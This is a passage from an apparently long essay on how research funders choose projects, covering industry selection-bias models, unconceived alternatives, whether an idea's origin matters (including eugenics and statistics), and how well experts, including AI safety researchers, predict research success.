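The sponsor funds any researcher whose methods make the drug look good enough, which in the main simulations means a success rate above 48%. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round. This gives her colleagues more of her data and makes newcomers more likely to copy her, but it does not change her own methods or beliefs. For example, if a researcher leaves and the other nineteen each run 75 trials, each has about a 5% chance of training the replacement. If one of them gets 100 extra trials, her chance rises to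 about 11%.

This funding makes the researchers less likely to agree on the better treatment, and larger grants have a stronger effect. The sponsor has no effect if everyone uses the same methods, because it then can't choose between researchers by their methods. Diverse methods make the community less reliable even without a sponsor, since some of them favour the drug by chance, and a sponsor can exploit this by funding the researchers who use those methods.

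A public funder can make this worse by rewarding productivity. Suppose it supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. A researcher who runs 60 would not qualify, but if the sponsor paid for 20 more, she would, and the public funder would then support her too. In the simulations, the community did much better when the public funder ignored trials that industry had paid for.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no real sponsor knows in advance which results a researcher's methods will produce. They built a model with a hundred scientists in which the sponsor must learn this by trial and error, and expected this to weaken the effect. The sponsor still disrupted agreement on the truth, and when methods were diverse enough, it could move the community to the opposite conclusion. Adding a second funder that chose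 scientists at random made this harder.

Neither model shows how common the effect is. A contribution to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* treats Holman and Bruner's model as a counterexample to the claim that industry money biases science by corrupting researchers, which seems the right way to use it. The model also assumes that researchers take each other's results at face value. Real cardiologists could have asked how their colleagues measured success and given less weight to trials that did not count deaths.

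Studies of real trials are consistent with the model but do not confirm it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto report that industry-funded trials are significantly more likely to favour the sponsor's product, although they do at least as well as other trials on standard quality checks. Selecting friendly researchers could explain this, but so could comparing the product with a badly chosen alternative or leaving disappointing results unpublished.

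### Theories that nobody has thought of

A funder could have supported Lown's approach because it existed, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford is concerned with theories that nobody has thought of. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its competitors, which is safe only if the true theory was among those they considered. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked before Stanford did whether anyone could dare to say that no other hypothesis is imaginable.

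Stanford argues that history gives us reason to worry, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their time would have supported reasonably well. For example, nearly all the observations physicists had in 1800 fitted both Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity, but nobody had thought of general relativity yet. Today's theories may be far more successful than most of those that scientists have abandoned, but Stanford's argument is about the people who think of theories, and it is harder to believe that today's scientists are more imaginative than Newton.

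Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied that scientific communities may have improved even if individual scientists have not, because the communities are now much larger and better connected. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, answers that these communities have probably become worse at producing radically new theories. Before the mid-nineteenth century, most scientists were amateurs who could pursue whatever they liked. Professional scientists needed their colleagues' approval to make a living, and after the Second World War they increasingly had to persuade a panel of experts to fund each project before starting it. The growth of large research groups then left younger scientists working on their seniors' ideas. Researchers under 40 received over half of the competitive research grants from the US National Institutes of Health in 1980, but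 fewer than 17% in 2003. Stanford adds that better connections also have a drawback, since models by Kevin Zollman suggest that a community that shares information faster is more likely to settle too early on a mistaken view.

The evidence that expert panels disfavour unorthodox work is fairly good. In one experiment that Stanford cites, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments more highly than equally strong studies of unorthodox ones. Stanford's claim that science has become worse overall is harder to establish. The grant figures show who receives money but don't measure how many new theories people think of, and Stanford admits it is hard to weigh these changes against the greater size and diversity of modern science.

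It is also unclear how widely the historical argument applies. Stanford limits it to fundamental theories of nature. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* denies that history gives evidence of unconceived alternatives in particular fields, but argues that people who believe a theory still need some evidence that no such alternatives exist.

### What testing against the world can do

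These arguments can lower our confidence that the best available theory is the best possible one. They don't show that a theory that has survived its tests is false, because the true theory may have been among those considered from the start. How much they lower our confidence depends on whether the tests only compare the theory with its known rivals or would also have shown it to be false if the truth were a theory nobody had proposed.

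Suppose theories A and B each have a 30% chance of being true, with a 40% chance that the true theory is one nobody has developed. An experiment then gives a result that is 100 times as likely if A is true as if B is. The table shows two possibilities for the undeveloped theories taken together.

| | Before the experiment | After, if the result is as likely on the undeveloped theories as on A | After, if it is a tenth as likely on them as on A |
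|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 43% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Some undeveloped theory | 40% | 57% | 12% |

A defeats B equally decisively in both cases, but in the first, A is still more likely to be false than true. In the second, A has predicted something that would be surprising on almost any other theory, so the experiment also counts against rivals that nobody has described. Okruhlik therefore slightly overstates her case when she says that we can only compare a theory with its existing rivals. A precise and surprising prediction can support a theory on its own, and a bad enough failure can refute one without any rival, as in the elephant example. The difficulty is that we have to guess how well undeveloped theories would have predicted the result, which Salmon avoided by comparing only named theories.

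We can avoid this guess when we know all the possible answers. A drug raises the death rate, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, so nobody needs to imagine a fourth possibility. This is why a single large trial could overturn the consensus about the heart drugs, even though several of the researchers who led it had taken industry money. But someone still had to decide to count deaths, and by then the drugs were already in wide use. A question about why something happens usually has no complete list of answers, so overlooking a rival explanation is a more serious problem there.

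Observations may also go unnoticed until someone has a theory that makes them important. Biologists long described the egg as waiting passively while the sperm burrowed into it. Photographs from 1895 showed small projections on a sea urchin's egg reaching towards the sperm. According to Okruhlik, biologists largely ignored these until some developed a rival account in which the egg clasps the sperm and draws it in. That account was still controversial when she wrote.

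It can therefore be worth looking for rivals even to a theory we believe. Stanford thought that people who believe our best theories are roughly true have less reason to look, since they expect to find nothing. Dellsén replies in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* that they also have more to gain. If they find a better theory, they will think it likely to be true, while a sceptic will expect it to be replaced too. If they find nothing, that is some evidence for the theory they already have. Dellsén does not claim that these gains always outweigh the lower chance of success. Stanford accepts that funding more unorthodox research would mean funding more work that achieves nothing.

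How much a failed search for alternatives should raise our confidence in a theory depends on who was searching. Suppose we think a theory is 60% likely to be true, and that if it is false, a search has a 40% chance of finding something better. If the search finds nothing, the theory's probability rises to 71%. But if the searchers share the assumptions that produced the theory, that chance might be only 5%, and their failure would raise the probability to 61%.

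## How can an idea's origin bear on whether it is worth pursuing?

If everyone who has looked for a rival to some theory had the same training, a funder has a reason to pay someone with different training to look again, even though this history does not imply that the theory is false. An idea's origin can bear in four ways on whether it is worth pursuing. The source may have a good or bad record. The idea may still depend on something that people took for granted where it arose. Someone's purposes may have determined which question it answers, and therefore who benefits. And several ideas with a common origin may all fail for the same reason. In each case, a critic also has to show that the history makes a difference to what the work would cost or yield now.

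### The source's record

Someone who knows little about a proposal except who made it can reasonably start from how that source's earlier proposals turned out. Kitcher uses track records this way in *Organizing Inquiry*, where he imagines citizens planning their society's research. The citizens need to know how likely each project is to succeed. If groups of experts give different probabilities, the citizens consider each group's past performance and ignore anyone with a personal stake in the project.

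This only works if the earlier proposals resemble the new one in the ways that matter, including what counted as success. When biologists proposed to sequence the human genome, they had an encouraging precedent. Early twentieth-century geneticists had solved basic problems by working on simple organisms that were easy to study instead of tackling human disease directly. Kitcher thinks a similar strategy justified the genome project as basic biology. But its champions promised Congress medical breakthroughs, and the record in medicine was much weaker. Understanding the molecular basis of a disease had brought a few partial successes in treatment and some cautionary failures.

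A record should also include how much the successes were worth. Suppose two laboratories have each finished ten projects. Six of the first laboratory's projects succeeded and were worth 20 each, or 120 in total. Only one of the second's succeeded, but it was worth 200. The second has the better record despite its lower success rate, but that record depends entirely on one project. So a record is least informative about bold research, where successes are rare and funders most want guidance.

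A source's track record is also weaker evidence if the people or methods behind it have changed, if the source had far more money than its rivals, or if its failures went unreported. The record matters less as the funder learns more about the proposal itself, since a good enough pilot study can make the source largely irrelevant.

### Assumptions from the original setting

An idea may depend on an assumption that everyone in the community where it arose took for granted. A critic who objects on this ground has to show that the idea still needs the assumption and that the assumption is doubtful, not just that the idea's inventors believed it.

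In *Inquiry Tickets*, DiMarco and Khalifa discuss a case from sociobiology, which explains social behaviour as a product of natural selection. In the 1970s the biologist David Barash placed a model of a male bluebird near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, three times at ten-day intervals. Before the eggs were laid, the males attacked both the model and their own mates. After that, the males left their mates alone. Barash inferred that the males were guarding against raising another male's young, a danger only before the female lays.

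Stephen Jay Gould, a critic of sociobiology, thought that much of the field was "a defense of existing social arrangements as part of our biology". If he was right, one might expect sociobiologists to overlook explanations that had nothing to do with passing on genes. Gould offered one such explanation, which was that the birds might have got used to the model because they had seen the same one each time. Someone could test this by showing the model for the first time to birds that had already laid their eggs.

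Another team investigated this in a larger study in 1978 and found that the males did not attack the model at any stage of nesting, although the females kept destroying it. The researchers had written that they hoped to confirm Barash's explanation, but they still tested it properly, and the result counted against it.

Gould's suspicions about the politics of sociobiology may have helped him notice the problem, but his objection would have been just as good without them. Showing the model to two pairs of birds in a fixed order could not separate the two explanations. Objections of this kind fail if later researchers have dropped or tested the assumption, or if the idea works without it. When the assumption is doubtful but cheap to test, its history is a reason to test it next rather than abandon the idea.

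### Whose question it is

*The importance of values for science* (Douglas, 2023) argues that scientists need social and ethical values to decide what is worth knowing. For example, recording the temperature of a piece of metal every day for years would yield many truths that nobody needs. Values are not sufficient, because existing knowledge limits what is feasible. A vaccine against all kinds of flu may be possible, but trying to make one against all viruses would be foolish. *Shaping science*, a study of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, likewise says that scientists' choice of problems depends largely on their values, within limits set by their discipline, reviewers and funders.

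DiMarco and Khalifa argue that such values need not bias the answers. Suppose the evidence supports two hypotheses equally, as it did when Gould criticised Barash. A scientist may have political reasons for pursuing a question whose answer would favour one of them. DiMarco and Khalifa call these reasons "inquiry tickets" because they get the inquiry started. Once scientists have the answer, they can choose between the hypotheses on the evidence alone. This defends the answers well but doesn't justify the choice of questions, because scientists could answer every question honestly and still ask only those that interest one part of society.

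Kitcher calls his standard for choosing research questions "well-ordered science". He imagines representatives of all the citizens, who learn what each line of research might achieve, explain their needs to one another and revise their preferences. He rejects a simple majority vote because most people don't know what the research might achieve. The representatives then list their priorities and agree on moral limits. Experts estimate the chances of success, a disinterested arbitrator uses their estimates to draw up research plans for various budgets, and the representatives choose a plan, voting if they can't agree. A society's science is well ordered if its institutions make the choices this discussion would have produced, even if the discussion never takes place.

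One of Kitcher's examples is the contraceptive pill. He supposes that men would originally have preferred a pill for women, that women would have preferred a pill for men, and that researchers followed the men's preference, though he admits that finding out would take detailed sociological work. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that women valued a male pill at 10 and a female pill at 8, and that either would at first have had drawbacks of 5, including price and side effects. The male pill would then have been worth 5 to them and the female pill 3. Years of research reduced the female pill's drawbacks to 2, so it is now worth 6, and women prefer it to a male pill that would still be worth only 5. If the same effort had gone into the male pill, it might now be worth 8. A funder who asked women today might miss this and conclude that the research had served them well.

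Neglecting a group's preferences at the start can make it seem sensible to go on neglecting them, which Kitcher calls the Nonrepresentational Ratchet. The history suggests that the male pill looks expensive only because few people have worked on making it cheaper, and this gives the funder a reason to reconsider. The funder would not have that reason if the male pill had proved expensive after just as much research.

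More generally, an objection to the original purpose fails if the people whom researchers ignored would choose the same question once they were well informed. Similarly, Kitcher thinks the public defence of the genome project was misleading, but that citizens who understood the biology might well have supported the project. The defence still did harm by creating pressure for quick medical results and distracting attention from problems such as genetic discrimination. A bad reason for starting research can therefore affect how people carry it out, even when the research is worth doing.

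### Programmes that may fail together

A common origin can also matter in a way that examining each programme separately would not reveal. Suppose a funder can support two research programmes, each with a 30% chance of success, and needs at least one to succeed. If the programmes are independent, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of at least one success is 51%.

Now suppose that both programmes need the same assumption, which is true with probability 0.5. If it is true, each programme succeeds with probability 0.6, independently of the other. If it is false, both fail. Each programme still has a 30% chance, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and a reviewer who assessed them separately would find nothing different. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

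0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.42.

The expected number of successes is 0.6 in both cases. The shared assumption makes it more likely that both programmes succeed (18% instead of 9%), but also more likely that both fail. A funder who simply wants as many successes as possible has no reason to mind. One who urgently needs a single success does, and the difference grows with the number of programmes:

| Number of programmes | Chance of at least one success if they are independent | Chance if they share the assumption |
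|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

However many related programmes the funder adds, the chance can never exceed 50%, because that is the chance that the assumption is true.

A second programme helps this funder only if the first one fails. After that failure, an independent programme would still have a 30% chance of success, but a related one would have only a 17% chance, because the shared assumption is now less likely to be true. The funder should therefore prefer an independent programme with an 18% chance to a related one whose chance was 30% before the first failed. A review panel that judged each programme separately, as panels often do, would choose the related one.

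Something like this happened in particle physics. Naturalness, the distrust of finely adjusted numbers that made supersymmetry attractive, also motivated several other theories. Fischer explains that it led many physicists to expect discoveries at energies not far above those at which they expected to find the Higgs boson. Much of the hope that a collider would soon confirm one of these theories came from this argument, which physicists have come to doubt as the searches have failed. Because the theories shared the argument, anyone who backed several of them to spread the risk reduced it less than they thought.

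Some searches at the same collider have a different rationale. Physicists know very little about dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, so they base these searches on which kinds of it the collider could detect. Such a search could succeed even if the argument from naturalness is wrong. But it is not fully independent of the other searches, because they all share the collider's limitations.

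Someone who argues from shared ancestry has to name what the programmes still have in common and give a reason to doubt it. Suppose two programmes share an assumption that is 90% likely to be true, and each has a one-in-three chance of success if it is. Each then has a 30% chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 50%, compared with 51% if they were independent. Related programmes can even have a better chance than independent ones. If the two give incompatible answers to the same question, they cannot both succeed, so the chance that one of them does is 30% + 30% = 60%. The approaches in Kitcher's model of divided labour were rivals of this kind.

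It also matters whether anyone can test the assumption early. Suppose a cheap experiment would settle it before the funder commits any money. If the assumption is true, the funder supports both related programmes and has an 84% chance of at least one success. If it is false, the funder supports two independent programmes and has a 51% chance. The average is about 68%, which is higher than if the funder had chosen the independent programmes from the start. An assumption is dangerous when nobody has noticed it, or when nobody can test it until all the money is spent.

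### Is an origin only a clue?

All these arguments use an idea's origin to identify something about the idea today, such as a doubtful assumption or a neglected group of people. One could conclude that origin only suggests where to look, and that after looking we should judge the idea by what we found. On this view, Gould was entitled to be suspicious of sociobiology, but once the new results were in, that suspicion should no longer have affected anyone's view of Barash's explanation.

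An idea's origin can still be very useful as a pointer to possible faults. A funder with two hundred proposals cannot check every assumption in each one, and the proposals' histories may suggest what to check first. Reviewers can also miss faults. If researchers in a tradition have often overlooked a certain kind of error, some doubt about their latest proposal may be reasonable even after a reviewer has found nothing wrong. But the origin is still serving as evidence of a present fault, so the doubt should shrink as reviews become more thorough.

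Others think an idea's origin can still be a reason for or against pursuing it after we know everything about its present features. The best case for this is complicity in a past wrong. Suppose we have two equally accurate sets of measurements of how the body responds to cold, one from volunteers and one from prisoners whom doctors forced into freezing water. We would learn the same from either, but many scientists would object to building on the second. Someone who thinks origin is only a pointer to present features can reply that the objection is about present effects, since using the data might hurt survivors or encourage other doctors to do the same. This explains much of the objection but perhaps not all of it. People might still feel they owed the victims something, if only an acknowledgement, even if no survivors were left and nobody was likely to repeat the experiment.

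Kitcher also mentions that a rich country may be able to afford research partly because of earlier injustices towards people whose needs its research now ignores. If so, this history gives those people a claim to attention that we could not discover by studying the research itself. This is a reason to consider their needs when choosing questions, but it does not count against any particular idea.

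An idea's origin can also affect whether the public trusts the research, and a funder should take this seriously. Douglas argues that people should base their trust in scientists partly on the scientists' values, as well as on their expertise and how well their expert community works, and that scientists should therefore be more open about their values. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. People from the same community might reasonably distrust a new study by the same institutions, even if its design were faultless. This doesn't make the origin an independent reason, because the distrust is a present fact, and the funder can find out how many people would refuse to take part and what might change their minds. If the distrust rests on a mistake about the history, it is still a drawback, but correcting the mistake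 would be a better response than dropping the research.

DiMarco and Khalifa (2022), in *Sins of inquiry*, offer a way to make such criticisms precise. They treat research as asking and answering questions, and criticism of it as a complaint that someone has broken a norm of that practice. They call these norms apokritic, after a Greek word for answering, and divide them into obligations and prohibitions. Under an obligation, some scientists who are capable of pursuing a question should do so if it has a certain feature. Under a prohibition, no scientist should pursue a question that has a certain fault, or "bug". A more important consideration can override either.

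A critic who objects to a question's origin has to say exactly what the problem is. A ban on any question that a eugenicist asked first would be terrible, because nobody could then study how two measurements vary together. A ban on questions that require experiments on people who have not consented is much better, but it concerns the research and not its history. A ban on questions that rely on data from people who did not consent does concern the past, and it is plausible. The independent-reason view therefore seems right about a small class of cases, in which the research would use something obtained by wronging others. It is much less plausible when the complaint is about who thought of the idea. Kitcher's point about injustice works better as an obligation on scientists who can help the people concerned than as a prohibition.

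### The eugenicists who founded statistics

Modern statistics is a test case for both positions, because its founders held repellent political views and almost every science uses their methods. *Historical Spotlight* credits Francis Galton with correlation and regression to the mean, and Karl Pearson with the correlation coefficient and the p-value. Ronald Fisher devised many other tests that scientists still use. All three promoted eugenics, the effort to encourage reproduction among people considered fit and suppress it among those considered unfit.

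Sources disagree about how bad Fisher's views were. *Evolution society renames Fisher Prize* (2021), a blog post by an opponent of the renaming, says his eugenics was directed at the lower classes, not at races, and that apparently none of his recommendations became policy. The International Biometric Society says he espoused racial inequality and encouraged political lobbying for eugenics. Whether his statistical tests work doesn't depend on who is right, though the answer matters a great deal to whether a society should name a prize after him.

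Clayton's Nautilus article, *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics* (2020), describes University College London as an epicentre of the early eugenics movement because of its ties to these three men. Clayton argues that the founders' aims damaged the methods themselves. On this account, significance testing began as a way to identify racial differences, and many of its theoretical problems are remnants of that purpose. *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, takes the opposite view, that the methods still hold up without the racism.

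A significance test calculates a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. Many fields call a result significant if this probability is below 5%. Suppose two groups' average scores on a test differ by half a point, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15. With 100 people in each group, the p-value is about 81%. With 20,000 in each group, the same trivial difference has a p-value below 0.1%, which makes it highly significant.

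This would suit someone who wanted to announce differences between races, so Clayton's history may help explain why the method attracted its inventors. But we can find the weakness from the calculation alone, and it would be just as serious if a brewer had invented the test to compare batches of barley. The remedy, reporting how large a difference is, would also be the same. Here the history can at most suggest where to look for problems. The blog post is right that we can separate the mathematics from the racism, but wrong to conclude that the methods are therefore free of problems.

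The founders' purposes no longer determine what questions statisticians ask. Doctors, for example, used statistics in the large trial that showed the heart drugs were killing patients. But some programmes can still have something like the original purpose. In 2018 University College London learned that a conference attended by "race scientists" and neo-Nazis had met there in each of the previous four years. Critics of the conference need not mention Galton, because its participants' own aims are objectionable enough. Judging statistics as a whole by its founders would put the conference and the heart trial in the same category.

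The most serious concern about statistics is that many fields inherited the same method. A flaw in it can mislead them all at once, so agreement among their results is less reassuring than it looks. Douglas notes that some social scientists, worried that others could not replicate published findings, have called for a stricter significance threshold than 5%. These concerns don't depend on the founders' ties to eugenics.

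The institutions that reconsidered Fisher's legacy mostly treated honouring him and using his work as separate matters. COPSS (2020), a committee of the presidents of statistical societies, retired its Fisher award and lecture to make the profession more just and inclusive. According to ProSocial World (2021), a Cambridge college acknowledged his fundamental contributions to statistics and genetics but decided that continuing to honour him would make the college less welcoming. Statisticians kept using his methods. A person's conduct is directly relevant to an award named after them because the award expresses admiration for them, which using their statistical test does not.

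This does not quite refute the view that an origin is a reason in its own right. Its defenders can say that there is some reason to avoid Fisher's methods but that their enormous usefulness outweighs it. A better test is to imagine a second method that is just as good in every way and has a blameless inventor. If origin is a reason in itself, we should prefer the second method. Perhaps we should, but only slightly. The reason seems about as weak as the sandwich shop reason that Fleisher thinks Sammy should ignore in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, and switching would probably not be worthwhile if the new method required any retraining.

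### Mistakes in arguing from origins

The most common mistake is guilt by association. Eugenicists invented correlation, but someone who calculates a correlation does not necessarily share their beliefs or continue their work. A critic has to identify what the new idea took from the old one. People make the same mistake in an idea's favor when they assume it is promising because it comes from a famous laboratory. Both arguments can seem convincing because sources do sometimes matter, but a claim that an idea's origin matters needs the same evidence whether it is meant to discredit the idea or to recommend it.

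Histories can also mislead by leaving things out. Astronomers developed the method of least squares to combine observations, and Fisher worked out much of his theory of experiments at an agricultural research station. A history of statistics can make the field look sinister by starting with Galton or innocent by starting with the astronomers, though every statement in it may be true. Critics could guard against this by deciding how far back to go before they start looking. They could also examine rival programmes just as closely, because an embarrassing origin gives no reason to choose between programmes if all of them have equally embarrassing origins.

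A subtler mistake is to count a project's origin again after assessing how that origin affected the project. Suppose that 60% of projects from one tradition have inadequate controls, compared with 20% of projects from elsewhere. Projects with adequate controls succeed 40% of the time, and the rest succeed 10% of the time. Before reading a proposal, a funder should give it a 22% chance of success if it comes from this tradition and a 34% chance otherwise. If the funder then finds that the controls are adequate, the chance is 40% wherever the proposal came from. A funder who marked it down again for its origin, by the same ratio as before (22 to 34), would wrongly give it 26%. The lower figure could be right only if projects from the tradition tended to have some other fault that the funder had not yet checked for.

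Reviewers can easily make the same mistake with programmes that share an assumption. In the earlier example, each programme's 30% chance already allows for the possibility that the assumption is false. A reviewer who notices the doubtful assumption and halves the figure to 15% has counted the doubt twice. The estimate for each programme should stay at 30%, and the shared assumption should affect only the estimate of how likely the two are to succeed or fail together.

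## How well can anyone predict which research will succeed?

A funder can combine estimates like that 30% correctly and still choose badly if the estimates are worthless. Feyerabend objected to demanding a guarantee of success before research begins, and his objection seems to apply to milder demands too. How well a theory performs depends on what people find when they work on it, so a scientist who takes up a new theory seems to be acting on hope. A scientist who turns it down has no better grounds for her choice, because she has no results against it either.

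Fischer replies that scientists can have more to go on than hope. A funder's estimates can be useful even if she can't say which ideas will succeed. They are useful if, for example, about three in ten of the ideas she gives a 30% chance succeed, and about one in ten of those she gives a 10% chance. She can check this by writing down her estimates and later comparing them with the results. Feyerabend's objection therefore leaves open the factual question of how well people can tell promising research from the rest.

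### Research with and without a deadline

In 2022 Jamie Shaw argued that for some research, nobody can predict which proposals will succeed. Under his equivalence principle, we can treat all research proposals as "equally viable forerunners of success", which would make choosing among them a matter of taste. Shaw applies the principle only to what he calls luxury science, meaning research with no deadline because nobody expects a practical use for it. One of his examples is experiments on Hawking radiation, the faint radiation that physicists expect black holes to give off. Despite the name, a lot of luxury science is cheap. Urgent science has a deadline set by practical or moral needs, and Shaw thinks we can have standards for choosing among urgent proposals.

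Shaw draws on studies that compare reviewers' scores for manuscripts or proposals with later measures of success, such as citations or use by policymakers. He concludes that the scores predict success to some degree over periods of less than five years, but not over longer ones.

Studies of this kind are hard to interpret. A funder usually sees results only from the proposals it paid for. If it funds only proposals that score at least 8 out of 10, a study can compare the eights with the nines but not with the threes. Reviewers could be very good at rejecting hopeless proposals and still appear unskilled because they can't rank the funded ones. Using citations to measure success can instead overstate reviewers' skill. Researchers may cite a paper partly because its author is famous, so reviewers who favoured famous applicants could appear to have predicted good science.

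The equivalence principle is therefore more plausible for the proposals left after reviewers reject the bad ones than for all proposals. A funder who has no idea of the remaining proposals' odds of success can still choose partly on grounds other than taste, by comparing costs and not spending everything on projects that would fail together.

Fischer, who thinks basic research has deadlines too, objects that Shaw ties predictability to the wrong thing. He agrees that the success of basic research is harder to predict, but thinks this is because it usually does not answer a well-defined need. When people know exactly what they need, they can divide the work into steps and check each one. Basic research more often has to change direction because of an unexpected result.

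AI risk research is a useful test of whether urgency makes research predictable, because some of it is urgent to anyone who expects dangerous systems soon, yet has no clear measure of success. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that it often involves forecasting the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have nothing to check the forecasts against. On Fischer's account, this work should be hard to judge despite its urgency, and the experiment that Baig and colleagues ran suggests that he is right.

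Other AI risk research does have a clear measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public tests already existed for these faults. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a model for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at the test scores and tried again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

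Feyerabend was right that only the research can show whether an idea succeeds. When a trial takes half an hour, researchers can just run it, so nobody has to be good at predicting which ideas will work. Prediction matters most when a project takes months or years, but then it also takes that long to find out whether the prediction was any good.

### The same ideas before and after the work

Reviewers rarely see how a random selection of the ideas they rated would turn out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up on a study in which experts in language processing had rated research ideas without knowing which came from other experts and which from an AI system. They had found the AI's ideas more novel. In the follow-up, 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, because the best researchers might otherwise have picked the human ideas and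 made the comparison unfair. Reviewers then rated the finished projects.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how much the average scores changed:

| What reviewers rated | Change for the AI's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. Before the work, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI's ideas at 6.00, compared with 4.83 for the experts'. Afterwards the experts' ideas scored higher, at 4.78 to 4.13, but the difference was not statistically significant.

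Reviewers of an idea alone must guess how its experiments will turn out, while reviewers of a finished project can see the results and tend to be stricter about methods. This explains why scores might fall in general, but not why scores for the AI's ideas fell so much further than the others. The AI was probably better at making ideas sound effective than at finding effective ones.

People usually hide an idea's origin from reviewers to prevent prejudice, but in this case that also removed useful information. A reviewer who knew each idea's origin and how far scores for each kind tend to fall could have taken about 1.35 points more off the AI's overall scores than off the experts', and been closer to the final ratings on average. But nobody knew the right correction until Si and colleagues had done the study. A reviewer who disliked AI might have taken off three points and ended up further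 from the final ratings than one who didn't know the origin. Once a project is finished, its results should replace the correction, since some of the AI's ideas will have done better than average.

The correction also applies only to the system that wrote those ideas, and newer systems may need a different one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested six newer language models in four research areas. The models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with human papers published in those areas in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the models' proposals below the human papers. These proposals, too, were better written than they were promising, since the gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success.

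Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. *IdeaTaste* takes this as a sign that the ideas were weak rather than overlooked by the field. That explanation is more likely, but the experts were again only predicting. Experts who share their field's assumptions may undervalue ideas that depart from them, and the only way to find out is to carry out some of these proposals, as Si and colleagues did.

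### Should reviewers see a famous name?

The same reasoning applies to an author's reputation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers have judged a set of proposals equally good without seeing the names. Half the proposals come from famous researchers and half from unknown ones, and 30% of the first group and 25% of the second later succeed. A reviewer who learns the name on a proposal should then move her estimate of its chance of success by only 2.5 percentage points, from 27.5% to either 30% or 25%.

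Now suppose that reviewers who see the name give the same proposal a 45% chance if the author is famous and a 15% chance if she is unknown. The name carries some information, but the reviewers give it so much weight that they would predict better without it. If they could not see the name and gave every such proposal a 27.5% chance, they would be wrong by only 2.5 points each time.

An experimenter can measure the reviewers' thirty-point difference by sending out one proposal under two names. A difference that large proves that fame influences reviewers, but not that it misleads them. To tell whether it misleads them, she also needs the real difference in success rates, here five points, which she can find only by following many proposals to the end. Funders who consult track records face the same difficulty, because a good record may be a reason to expect success and still be given far too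 much weight.

A large effect of fame is harder to excuse in reviews of finished papers than in reviews of proposals. The reviewer of a paper can read the argument and the results, so the author's name should add little beyond some assurance that she reported her experiments honestly. A proposal leaves much more open, including whether the applicant can do the work.

### How far AI safety researchers agree

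*TASTE* tests whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do, and building it also showed how much those researchers agree with each other. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They asked Claude to work out what questions might have led to these proposals, added some of their own, and kept 45 questions. Claude then wrote 135 new proposals to answer them.

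Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the new proposals. For each question, four of them read the three proposals, gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, and recorded their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This was sensible, since two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other.

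| Judgements of proposals for the same question | Agreement with researchers from the other discussion |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |

When these researchers had to choose between two proposals for the same question, their first opinions agreed barely more often than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Discussion helped only when the researcher was strongly confident afterwards.

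For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could address different questions. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. For each of the remaining 92 pairs, they treated the researcher's preference as the right answer. To estimate how well other experts would do, they took a score for each proposal from someone in the other discussion. The proposal with the better score was the right answer 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs for which a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

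The 77% measures only whether experts agree, and only on pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because someone had a strong and confident preference. It is therefore weak evidence about the close decisions that take up most of a funder's time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so nobody knows how often the preferred one would have produced better research.

Agreement can make experts look worse than they are, or better. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

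p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 53% would mean that each expert is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean about 87%. Experts who seem to be almost guessing may therefore know something, and combining their opinions would help, since a majority of nine experts who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 77% of the time. But if the experts all share a mistaken assumption, they can agree very often and still be wrong, and adding more experts who share it will not help.

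In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know about relevant earlier work. A funder could reduce these mistakes by giving reviewers more time. The two largest specific causes were different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations (23%), and different views about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count (21%). More careful reading would not settle these disagreements, though better evidence could settle the ones about facts.

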